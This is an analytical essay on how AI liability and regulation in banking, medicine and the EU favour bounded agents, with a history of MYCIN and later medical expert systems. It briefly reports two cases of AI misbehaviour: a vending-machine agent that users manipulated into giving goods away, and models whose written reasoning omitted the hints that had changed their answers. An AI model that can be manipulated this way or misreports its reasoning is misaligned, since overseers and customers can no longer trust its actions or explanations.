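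Liability is weaker still when harm is hard to prove. A customer whose refund the agent refuses because of their postcode cannot tell that people elsewhere got their money. The revised directive does not help, because the damage it covers does not include discrimination. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over reviving AI liability rules. Italy has gone ahead alone, with disclosure of evidence and a presumption of causation that the defendant can rebut.

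Liability also does little to deter a company that could not pay damages. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a start-up with £50,000 in assets runs an agent that has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a £5 million loss. The expected harm is £5,000 a year, but the start-up can lose at most £50,000, so its own expected loss is £50. A safeguard that removed the risk for £1,000 a year would cost far less than the expected harm. A large competitor with the same agent would have a financial reason to buy it, but the start-up would not. The Italian decree lets victims claim directly from the defendant's liability insurer, which helps only if the defendant has a policy that covers the loss.

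## What must banks, hospitals and other regulated firms prove about their AI?

Many people who lose money to an AI's mistake never sue, and some never learn of the mistake. Supervisors can act before anyone complains. A bank examiner can ask for the tests, the records and the name of the responsible manager while the system still seems to work well, and a company that makes diagnostic software may need a regulator's permission before selling it.

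US banking rules, medical software rules and the EU's AI Act overlap a good deal. Together they cover validation (documented testing that a system does what its owner claims), control of later changes, record-keeping, reasons for decisions, and human oversight. Each duty makes some designs easier to defend than others.

Suppose a bank offers personal loans of up to $20,000 and receives 50,000 applications a year. It could build a loan-review agent in two ways. In the bounded version, a language model copies figures from the applicant's payslips and credit report into a form, a conventional statistical model calculates a score from the form, and a loan officer decides. The open-ended version is given the application and told to decide whether the bank should lend. It chooses what to look up, including on the web, weighs whatever it finds, writes to the applicant and records the decision.

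### Validation before use

From April 2011 the main American text on validation was SR 11-7, a letter from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the letter's main ideas. A bank checks that a model's design and data suit the job, compares its output with what later happened, and keeps monitoring it. Independent experts with enough standing in the bank to force changes should criticise the model. All this normally starts before the bank first uses the model. A bank that can't wait should limit the model's use or watch it more closely in the meantime.

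The bounded version suits this routine. A reviewer can list the inputs to the scoring model and ask why each should predict repayment. A clerk can check the language model's output against the payslips. Testing the score takes longer, because defaults may not appear for a year or two. The bank also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The open-ended version may weigh different things for each applicant, so nobody can write down its design in the same way, and the bank has to rely on test results. If 300 representative applications produce no errors, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a system that erred 1% of the time would get through 300 cases without an error only about 5% of the time. To show a rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the bank would need about 3,000 cases without an error. These numbers are the same however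 many routes the agent can take, so freedom alone doesn't make a system untestable. But the results are only reliable if somebody knows the right answer in each case and next month's applications resemble the test cases.

The second condition can fail badly. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office. The first attempt lost money, but performance there improved substantially after Anthropic used better models and oversight tools. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, however, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Users found it easy to manipulate, and people who want a loan have a much stronger motive to try than office workers using a vending machine.

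The 2026 guidance doesn't cover the open-ended version, because it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose controls through its ordinary risk management. It also excludes simple rule-based software. The statistical scoring model is the only part of either design that clearly falls within the guidance, so a bank that replaces that model with an agent moves outside it. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that this left bankers to sort out the risks of agents themselves.

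The gap lasted until November, when the OCC (2026) issued a framework to help its examiners assess generative and agentic AI, which it calls "super intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI. The framework covers sixteen topics, starting with defining a system's purpose and what it may do. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that, under the framework, one round of validation may not be enough when a system's output varies from run to run or when a supplier can alter the model.

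Before software that counts as a medical device goes on sale, regulators generally require its maker to provide evidence that it works for a stated use, such as detecting suspected strokes on brain scans of adults. The stated use determines what is tested. An agent that does whatever a doctor asks has no such use, so its maker would have to choose a few jobs for it and collect evidence on each. This requirement is probably the strongest push towards bounded design in any of the validation rules, because the maker must limit the software's purpose before its performance is assessed.

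The EU's AI Act also requires testing for uses it classes as high-risk, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's performance measures (accuracy, consistency and robustness) fit agents poorly. The Act also assumes that a system's limits and risks stay fairly stable after deployment, which isn't true of an agent that can pick new tools and goals.

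### Changes after approval

A supplier can change a model on its servers without any action by the bank. Suppose the supplier releases six versions a year, the bank reruns its 300 test applications each time, and an expert takes 20 minutes to grade each decision. Retesting the open-ended design would then take 600 hours a year. In the bounded design, a new language model affects only the form-filling, and a clerk can grade a form in two minutes, so retesting would take 60 hours. The bank could also require the supplier to keep the old version available, which would help both designs until the supplier retires it.

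An agent that keeps notes on past cases and consults them raises a harder problem, because it changes every day without a new release. An agent the bank tested on Monday may treat self-employed applicants differently by Friday, even though its version number is the same. The bank can switch the memory off or let the agent use new notes only after a test, and either choice makes the agent more bounded.

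Suppliers can also add agents to software the bank already has. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* warns that this can happen without a contract change, and suggests terms requiring suppliers to report material changes and give the bank audit rights.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed answer. Ordinarily, a maker has to return to the FDA before making a significant change to a medical device. Since December 2022, US law has let the maker submit a plan for future changes (a "predetermined change control plan") along with the device. The maker lists the changes it intends, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without asking again.

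For the stroke detector, a plan might say that the maker will retrain the software on images from new types of scanner, and will release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans kept out of training. The maker would not need a new application for a version that passes this test, but would need one to extend the software to children, because that changes who the device is for.

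The EU's AI Act has a similar rule: a change doesn't require a new assessment if the provider set it out in the original one. Both systems allow a good deal of learning after approval, as long as the maker can describe it beforehand. They favour scheduled releases with a pass mark, and it isn't obvious how an agent that learns from each case would fit their rules.

### Records

An American lender must keep a consumer's application, and the information it used to judge it, for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. With a bounded AI system, the lender would keep a few documents, a form and a score. An open-ended system might read eleven web pages about one applicant, and the lender would need to save a copy of each because web pages change.

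Those copies could also be used as evidence against the bank. Suppose the agent searches for an applicant's name and opens a church newsletter. Lenders may not consider religion, and the log now shows that the agent opened the newsletter just before refusing the loan. A loan officer who glanced at the same page would have left no such record. The cheapest remedy is to take away the agent's web access, so keeping good records gives the bank a reason to limit the agent.

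Brokers face stricter rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep business communications for at least three years, and to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can alter or with a full history of changes and deletions. From late 2021 American regulators fined banks and brokers more than $2 billion because staff had discussed business on WhatsApp and personal phones, where the firms kept no copies. If the bank's brokerage arm used the loan agent to answer clients who borrow against their shares, it would have to keep those messages. It could do this by letting the agent write only through the bank's recorded channels. An agent free to open an email account, or to deal with a client's own agent on an outside platform, could break the rule even if everything it wrote was true.

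The OCC's framework covers records more loosely. National Law Review's summary includes keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) adds that a bank may need records of approvals and interventions to show that its human oversight worked, and records of activity to show that an agent stayed within its authority. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that when AI gives customers wrong information, the OCC suggests identifying everyone affected, working out the harm to each and having somebody independent check that the bank has put things right. A bank can do that only if it has searchable records of every answer the AI gave.

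Under the AI Act, high-risk systems must log events automatically, and the firms that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents' multi-step reasoning can make their results hard to trace.

Of the five duties, record-keeping favours bounded AI the least. Software can log every page it opens and every message it sends, which no employee does, so a well-built autonomous agent could satisfy an examiner more easily than a branch full of loan officers. The rules penalise unrecorded actions, so an agent can do a great deal as long as it logs what it does. But a complete log can run to hundreds of lines for each loan, and at 50,000 loans a year somebody has to decide which records to read.

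### Reasons for a decision

An American lender that refuses credit to a consumer must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, the lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. The reasons must be the factors the lender actually used.

A bank that uses a simple scoring model can meet this duty by arithmetic. Say the pass mark is 640 out of 680, and an applicant scores 610. She lost 40 points for two missed payments, 25 because debt payments take up half her income, and 5 for a recent change of address. The first two are the principal reasons, and anyone can check the sum. A language model could safely turn them into a polite letter, provided the bank checks that it hasn't added a third reason.

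If the bank asks the open-ended agent why it refused her, it will get a fluent answer that may be wrong. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 about 39% of the time. Newer models may report their reasoning more faithfully, but the bank would have to establish that for its own agent. Until then, a letter listing the agent's stated reasons could break Regulation B even if the refusal was sensible.

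Loan officers can also be wrong about why they refused someone. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often explain their choices by factors that made no difference to them. Software is easier to check, because the bank can rerun the same application with one fact changed. If the agent refuses the applicant 90 times in 100, but only 20 times in 100 once her missed payments are removed, the missed payments were a real reason. This method is expensive on a large scale. A bank that refuses 30% of its 50,000 applicants a year and tests five possible reasons with 20 reruns each would need 1.5 million extra runs a year. It is also unclear whether a court would accept a reason that the bank worked out by experiment after the decision.

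The OCC's examiners will look at the same point. According to Legal 500, the framework's risk scores depend partly on whether the bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for these refusal notices.

In medicine the reasons go to the clinician, and giving them can spare software from regulation as a device. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

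- It doesn't analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as test results, a patient's notes or published guidelines.
- It supports a health professional with recommendations and doesn't direct the decision.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

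For example, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, as long as it meets the other conditions. If the same software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it is a device. The FDA is equally lenient with software that predicts heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, unless it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. Until January 2026 the FDA was stricter with software that offered only one recommendation. It now tolerates a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

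An agent that prescribed the antibiotic itself would fail the third and fourth conditions, because it would leave no recommendation for anyone to review. A maker who wants to avoid the device process therefore has a financial reason to build software that only gives advice and shows the basis for it. Under the first condition, software that reads a scan is a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its work, so a very cautious tool can face more regulation than a less cautious one that reads only text.

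Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA also considers time pressure because, in its view, a clinician making a time-critical decision may be unable to review the basis for advice. According to Covington, the agency still hasn't defined "time-critical". The National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is. Covington found nothing specific in the guidance about AI or tools for patients, so a maker of medical agents has to infer how the guidance applies to them.

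### Human oversight

The OCC's main principle is that controls should tighten as the possible consequences get worse, however simple or sophisticated the technology. For example, it says a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Under this principle, the bank should be more concerned with what the loan agent has permission to do than with how freely it reasons.

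Legal 500 reports that the framework's illustrative risk tiers put real-time credit decisions in the top tier, "critical", and AI-assisted underwriting one tier lower. Presumably underwriting ranks lower because a person still makes the decision. If so, the loan officer in the bounded version moves the bank down a tier. How much that helps the bank depends on the examiner, because the OCC attaches no fixed controls to any tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

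Examiners had been asking about oversight for months before the framework appeared. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report, described questions about kill switches, human oversight and whether AI could reach data beyond its limits. Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), also from Reuters, reported that by October the questions covered who monitors and approves agents' actions, whether people stay involved in key decisions and how a bank would shut an agent down. The regulators had not yet told banks what the right answers were. European supervisors were asking euro zone banks to make sure they could switch AI systems off and restart them in a controlled way.

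Human oversight also has to be meaningful. According to Steptoe, the OCC takes this to mean that the person has enough information, enough authority and a practical ability to intervene. The officer who accepts a prepared decision every twelve seconds lacks the practical ability to intervene. The OCC had to apply the idea to itself, since it used AI to help prepare the framework and had a person review, edit and approve the text.

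Some rules require a person to decide only when the decision is unfavourable. Since January 2025, California has required health insurers to have a licensed clinician make any decision to deny, delay or reduce care on medical grounds, but insurers may still let software approve care. Regulation B similarly requires lenders to give reasons only for refusals. One compromise for the loan bank would be to let the AI approve applications alone and have an officer handle the refusals. At ten minutes a case and $45 an hour, reviewing all 50,000 applications would cost $375,000 a year, while reviewing only the 15,000 heading for refusal would cost $112,500. The bank would still want some check on approvals, because bad loans cost it money.

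Other insurance supervision is more general. The model bulletin that American state insurance commissioners adopted in December 2023 calls for insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, with testing and records, but it doesn't address agents specifically or require human approval.

Under EU data protection law, people can generally object to decisions with serious effects that software makes alone, and a nominal human role may not exempt a firm from this rule. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Schufa, a German credit bureau, was itself making an automated decision when it produced a score that lenders relied on heavily. If a bank kept an officer merely to accept the score, the score could therefore legally count as the decision.

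The AI Act has more detailed rules for high-risk systems. The people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Gardhouse and colleagues find this approach ill-suited to agents meant to work largely without people. An overseer can stop an agent that takes forty steps a minute, but will rarely know in time that it needs stopping. A bank could meet the duty by requiring human approval before the few steps that matter, such as sending a refusal letter or paying out a loan, which is again a bounded design.

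### What Europe's delay does to incentives

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as credit scoring and life and health insurance. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the duties for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws to 2 August 2028. Its main justification was that the technical standards firms need to follow weren't ready.

The delay weakens the incentive less for buyers who expect to keep a system longer. A bank that signs a five-year contract in December 2026 will spend four of those years under the new duties, so it still has reason to ask for logs and approval steps now. A bank that rents an agent by the month can ignore the duties for another year, then switch. Agents are easier to replace than older banking software, so the delay probably matters more for them.

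Firms that prepared early for the August 2026 deadline also paid for work that their competitors could put off. If they conclude that deadlines tend to move, fewer of them will prepare early for December 2027.

As passed in 2024, the EU AI Act exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when its duties began, until their design changed significantly. If the same rule applies to the new dates, suppliers gain by launching before December 2027 and then changing their systems as little as possible. The bounded loan reviewer could keep that exemption for years, while an agent whose supplier keeps adding tools would probably lose it quickly.

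The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for human intervention when a lender has used automated processing to assess them, including an explanation of the assessment and a review of the decision. These explanation and oversight duties apply to loan agents a year before the AI Act's do, so a lender whose agent cannot explain a refusal breaches the directive even if the agent isn't yet subject to the Act.

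The Act's definition of high-risk slightly favours bounded designs. A system that performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk class even in a listed field, unless it profiles people, as a credit assessment does. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents aren't high-risk anyway, because the class depends on what a system is used for. The kettle shop could give its refund agent any degree of autonomy without taking on high-risk duties.

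### How much force the duties have

| Rule | What it covers | What a firm risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| US model guidance, April 2026 | Conventional models, mainly at banks with assets above $30 billion | No criticism for that alone, though examiners can act on unsafe practices or breaches of law |
| OCC framework, November 2026 | Generative and agentic AI at national banks | No formal finding for that alone |
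| Regulation B | Refusals of credit | Enforcement and lawsuits by applicants |
| SEC record rules | Brokers' communications and records | Fines, even where no client lost money |
| FDA device rules | Software that counts as a medical device | Action to stop its sale |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Listed uses such as credit scoring | From December 2027, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

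The two American documents that deal most directly with testing and supervising models are the weakest in the table. SR 11-7 was also only guidance, yet large banks hired whole teams of validators because examiners criticised departures from it. Under the 2026 version, examiners no longer do so. Their questions may still have some of the same effect, since a bank can rarely be sure which answer will lead to trouble. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also promised a request for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, which could lead to firmer rules.

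But American supervisors don't seem to want that. In May the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said she expected risk management to support the adoption of agentic AI, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that the FDIC has asked how its examinations can leave room for banks to pilot new technology. Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to withdraw recent limits on examiners' powers, which she says leave banks more exposed to cyber attacks.

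The stronger rules can still fail if firms decide for themselves whether they apply. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit of any automated hiring tool that substantially assists or replaces a person's judgment, but each employer decides whether its tool does so. When researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers in the law's first months, they found 18 published audits. Some of the others may not have used such tools. But an employer that did could avoid the audit by saying that a manager always made the final choice, and nobody outside the company could check. A bank whose loan officer only nominally reviewed the AI's decisions would be taking a bigger risk, provided its examiners check the times in the approval log.

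## Why did medical expert systems stay out of the clinic?

Software that shows its reasoning and leaves the decision to a professional has existed for about fifty years. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, which advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from specialists' knowledge. MYCIN explained its advice on request and could not prescribe anything itself. It did well compared with Stanford's own specialists, but doctors never used it in routine care.

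MYCIN was a bounded system that was open to inspection and left decisions to people, yet it stayed out of the clinic. That is awkward for the argument that buyers reward software with these features. One common explanation is that doctors and hospitals feared lawsuits, which would make MYCIN an early case of liability holding AI back.

### How MYCIN reached a recommendation

MYCIN stored its knowledge as if-then rules. The original program had 200, and by 1978 it had almost 500. Most rules carried a certainty factor. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* describes this as a number from −1, meaning the conclusion is certainly false, to +1, meaning it is certainly true.

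Under one MYCIN rule, if an organism grown from a patient's sample is Gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped and able to grow without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence, 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*. If the laboratory is sure of the first two facts but the doctor enters the third with a certainty of 0.7, MYCIN takes the lowest of the three certainties, 0.7, and multiplies it by the rule's 0.6 to get 0.42. If a second rule supports *Bacteroides* at 0.5 on other evidence, the two combine to 0.42 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.42), or 0.71. Each agreeing rule raises the total, which never passes 1.

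A further rule lists drugs for *Bacteroides*, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol first at 0.99 each and erythromycin at 0.57. Another rule excludes clindamycin and erythromycin if the patient has meningitis, so chloramphenicol then heads the list.

MYCIN worked backwards from the question of which organisms needed treatment. It found the rules that could settle the question and prompted the doctor for the facts those rules required. When prompted about oxygen, for example, a doctor could type WHY to see the *Bacteroides* rule. Typing HOW showed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*, expected experts to accept a program more readily if it could explain its reasoning.

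MYCIN's explanations could show which rule it had applied but not the biology behind the rule. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the developers' 1984 book, concedes that some of MYCIN's answers were hard to follow. Still, MYCIN displayed the rule it was actually using, so a doctor who disagreed could point to the faulty rule.

### How well the programs performed

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with people on ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a senior trainee in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student each used the same written summaries to choose a treatment for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions and the treatments the patients had actually received,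 100 in all, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

| Prescriber | Share of ratings "acceptable" | Cases (of 10) where most judges accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
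| Infectious disease trainee | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN had the highest share of acceptable ratings, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80. The study is good evidence that MYCIN advised about as well as Stanford's specialists, but weak evidence that it advised better. MYCIN worked from tidy summaries prepared in advance, so the study doesn't show how well it would have advised from facts typed by a tired doctor at night. The computer scientist John McCarthy once entered, as a joke, that a male patient's sample came from amniotic fluid, and MYCIN accepted it.

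INTERNIST-1, from the University of Pittsburgh, covered all of general internal medicine. Its developers tested it on 19 diagnostic exercises from the New England Journal of Medicine. It found 25 of the 43 confirmed diagnoses, while clinicians at the patients' hospital found 28 and the experts who discussed the cases in print found 35. *Internist-I, an Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (1982) concluded that the program was "not sufficiently reliable for clinical applications", partly because it could not reason about anatomy or time, or explain itself. Its unreliability is enough to explain its absence from the wards, without a legal explanation. MYCIN's absence needs another explanation, because its advice was good within its specialty.

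### Time, upkeep and the doctors themselves

MYCIN's builders said practical problems kept it out of the clinic. According to *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of their book, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a series of questions, usually 50 or 60. A consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour when the computer was busy. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on other Stanford computers, which the team never connected to MYCIN. At that rate, a doctor with ten such patients a day would have spent at least five hours at the terminal.

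The best evidence for this explanation is the same group's next work. ONCOCIN helped doctors manage chemotherapy for patients in cancer trials, and Stanford's cancer clinic began limited use of it in May 1981. It put the paper form that doctors already filled in at each visit on a screen, proposed a treatment while the doctor typed, and let the doctor change it. A session took five to seven minutes and replaced work the doctor would have done anyway. PUFF, a program for interpreting lung tests, used MYCIN's reasoning engine but took its data straight from the instruments, and a San Francisco hospital used it routinely. The comparison with MYCIN is imperfect because oncologists helped design ONCOCIN and had reason to want it. But the country and decade were the same, as was the hospital in ONCOCIN's case, so something other than the law probably made the difference.

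Upkeep mattered too, though more as a consequence than a cause. The team decided to stop work on MYCIN in 1978, and within five years its rules were out of date because new antibiotics had changed the standard treatments. A hospital that relied on MYCIN would have needed an expert to keep rewriting the rules, and two of the project's infectious disease specialists were leaving Stanford. Medical funding had also run out after three years, and later grants paid only for research on AI. These problems explain why MYCIN's decline was permanent, but not why no hospital wanted it enough to pay for the upkeep.

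Medical expert systems stayed out of the clinic partly because doctors saw no problem for them to solve. MYCIN's developers had evidence that physicians often chose the wrong antibiotic, but most physicians seemed satisfied with their choices. The 146 doctors surveyed in Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* were not hostile to computers, and on average accepted 5.5 of eight proposed uses of them in medicine. Asked to rate what an advisory program should be able to do, from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important), they rated explaining its decisions highest, at 1.42, and never making a wrong diagnosis at −0.45. So these doctors valued auditability more than perfect reliability, at least on a questionnaire. MYCIN could explain its decisions, but a consultation could have taken them half an hour or more at a terminal.

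### The liability hypothesis

In 1985 Randolph Miller, who had helped build INTERNIST-1, wrote an article with Kenneth Schaffner and Alan Meisel in the Annals of Internal Medicine on the ethical and legal questions such programs raised. One question was whether a court would treat a faulty program as a defective product, which could make its maker liable even without negligence, or as a professional service, where a patient has to prove negligence. They had little case law to go on, and a hospital's lawyer could reasonably have found that uncertainty alarming.

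There is little sign that liability kept MYCIN out of the clinic. The team stopped work seven years before the article appeared, and *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* does not include liability in its list of barriers. In the survey, doctors thought serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice, were slightly unlikely (0.32, on a scale where positive numbers mean unlikely). They were more worried about government control, higher costs and patients blaming the computer. This is weak evidence about doctors in general, because 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 41% of the other doctors whom Teach and Shortliffe approached replied.

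Companies' behaviour is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. By the early 1990s doctors could buy at least four diagnostic programs, including QMR, a descendant of INTERNIST-1. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, published in 1994, tested them on 105 difficult cases. Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis was on its list in 52% to 71% of cases. If fear of lawsuits had been the main obstacle, companies would probably not have sold programs that missed so many diagnoses.

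That test also weakens the idea that a lack of accepted validation kept the programs out, because four companies were selling their products before anyone had written the test cases, a job that took ten experts. MYCIN was harder to validate because its eight judges disagreed. In one case four of them prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, while the other four added a second drug and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Without an agreed right answer, a hospital could not set a pass mark. It would also have been impractical to ask eight specialists for 100 judgments each time somebody changed a rule. These problems would have made a cautious hospital hesitate, but there is no record of one that wanted MYCIN and turned it down for lack of proof.

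The FDA did not block these systems either. Its draft policy on medical software, published in 1987 and revised in 1989, would have left most advisory programs unregulated if a competent professional could intervene before they affected a patient. The FDA never finalised the draft and withdrew it in 2005. The draft came too late to affect MYCIN, but it gave later companies a reason to keep a doctor involved in decisions, much as the 21st Century Cures Act does today.

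Liability may have shaped these programs indirectly. *Major Lessons from This Work* mentions "an element of legal liability" behind doctors' demand for explanations, since a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding why may be negligent. On that reading, the law helped to make medical software advisory and explainable, but the half-hour consultations then kept it out of use. Nobody in the 1970s offered hospitals a program that prescribed alone, so the period doesn't show whether liability would have stopped one.

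### What hospitals and clinics did adopt

Hospitals did adopt software that gives advice, in the form of alerts. When a doctor orders a drug through an electronic record, the system checks the order against the patient's allergies and other medicines and warns of any conflict. *Computer-Based Diagnostic Expert Systems in Rheumatology* (2014) lists detecting drug interactions among the uses of software that had affected routine care.

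LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City went further and used this approach for MYCIN's own task. Its program read the patient's record, proposed antibiotics and doses, and left the choice to the doctor. R. Scott Evans and colleagues reported the results in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1998. In the two years before the program, an intensive care unit had 206 cases among 1,136 patients in which the drug did not match the infection. With the program it had 12 among 545, a fall from about 18 per 100 patients to about 2. The study compared two periods and did not randomise patients, so other changes in the unit may have contributed. The program's clear advantage over MYCIN was that nobody had to type in information the hospital already had on record.

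However, drug safety alerts are a poor example of a product that buyers love. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts. From 2011 the US government also paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records that could check for drug interactions, so some of the demand came from the government.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a test for diabetic eye disease and the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular checks. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns one of two results, referral to an eye specialist or a repeat test in a year.

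The maker tested the device prospectively on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The pass marks, set in advance, required it to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. Among the 819 patients with complete results, it detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%. Among 1,000 such patients, about 240 would have the disease. The device would miss 31 of them and send 71 people without the disease to a specialist unnecessarily.

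Those numbers help explain why the company could accept liability for the device's errors and carry malpractice insurance for them. The software performs one task on one kind of photograph, so its maker can estimate how often it will be wrong and how much each mistake will cost. An unnecessary referral leads to an extra appointment. Most patients whose disease the software misses get another chance at diagnosis a year later, although some may lose sight in the meantime. In 2019 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that makers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its failures.

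A narrow purpose doesn't guarantee that doctors will use a system. *Major Lessons from This Work* lists narrowness among MYCIN's weaknesses, because few doctors would buy an expensive computer for something as rare as meningitis. Diabetes is far more common, and from 2021 doctors had a billing code for autonomous eye screening. But a 2023 study in NEJM AI found only about 15,000 insurance claims for the screening by June 2023, in a country with some 38 million diabetics. Narrowness, a good trial and an insured maker got the screening device permission to act alone, but clinics still had to buy a camera and fit the test into a visit.

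### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

In December 2025 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. A patient picks a drug they already take and answers clinical questions, and if the AI finds no problem it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, according to Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, attention deficit drugs and injections. The AI passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the AI handles that class without them.

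The evidence for Doctronic's AI is thin compared with that for the eye device. Doctronic told regulators that its AI had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent care cases, and the company did the review itself. The 250 supervised renewals should catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. An AI that made a dangerous error once in 1,000 renewals would make none in 250 about 78% of the time. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gives an example of what could go wrong. A patient renewing a prescription mentions a headache or a rash, and somebody has to judge whether the drug is causing it.

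Doctronic wants the doctor out of the process because it charges only $4 for a renewal. If a doctor's time costs $180 an hour, a 90-second review would cost $4.50, more than the fee. The fee also has to cover losses from serious errors. Even if the company had no other costs, an average loss of $100,000 per serious error would mean it could afford fewer than one in 25,000 renewals. Doctronic would need about 75,000 renewals without a serious error to show a rate that low.

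Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, so patients have somebody to claim from. That removes one legal obstacle, but the medical objections remain. The AMA's chief executive warned in January of serious risks to patients if AI works without input from doctors. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the board wanted the pilot halted. The FDA had declined to comment and treated the matter as outside its remit, though its former chief counsel told Politico that the agency might step in later. The board's objections seem not to have stopped the pilot, since *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still described the state on 12 October as letting algorithms handle routine renewals. The state justifies this by a shortage of clinicians.

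### What carries over to today's AI

If the pattern holds, doctors will adopt AI that saves them time and uses data they already have, whether or not it explains itself well. Autonomy will come first in jobs like retinal screening and repeat prescriptions, where the AI chooses among a few answers and someone can insure against its errors. Expert systems give little support to the stronger claim that buyers reward limits for their own sake, since MYCIN had many limits and still stayed out of the clinic.

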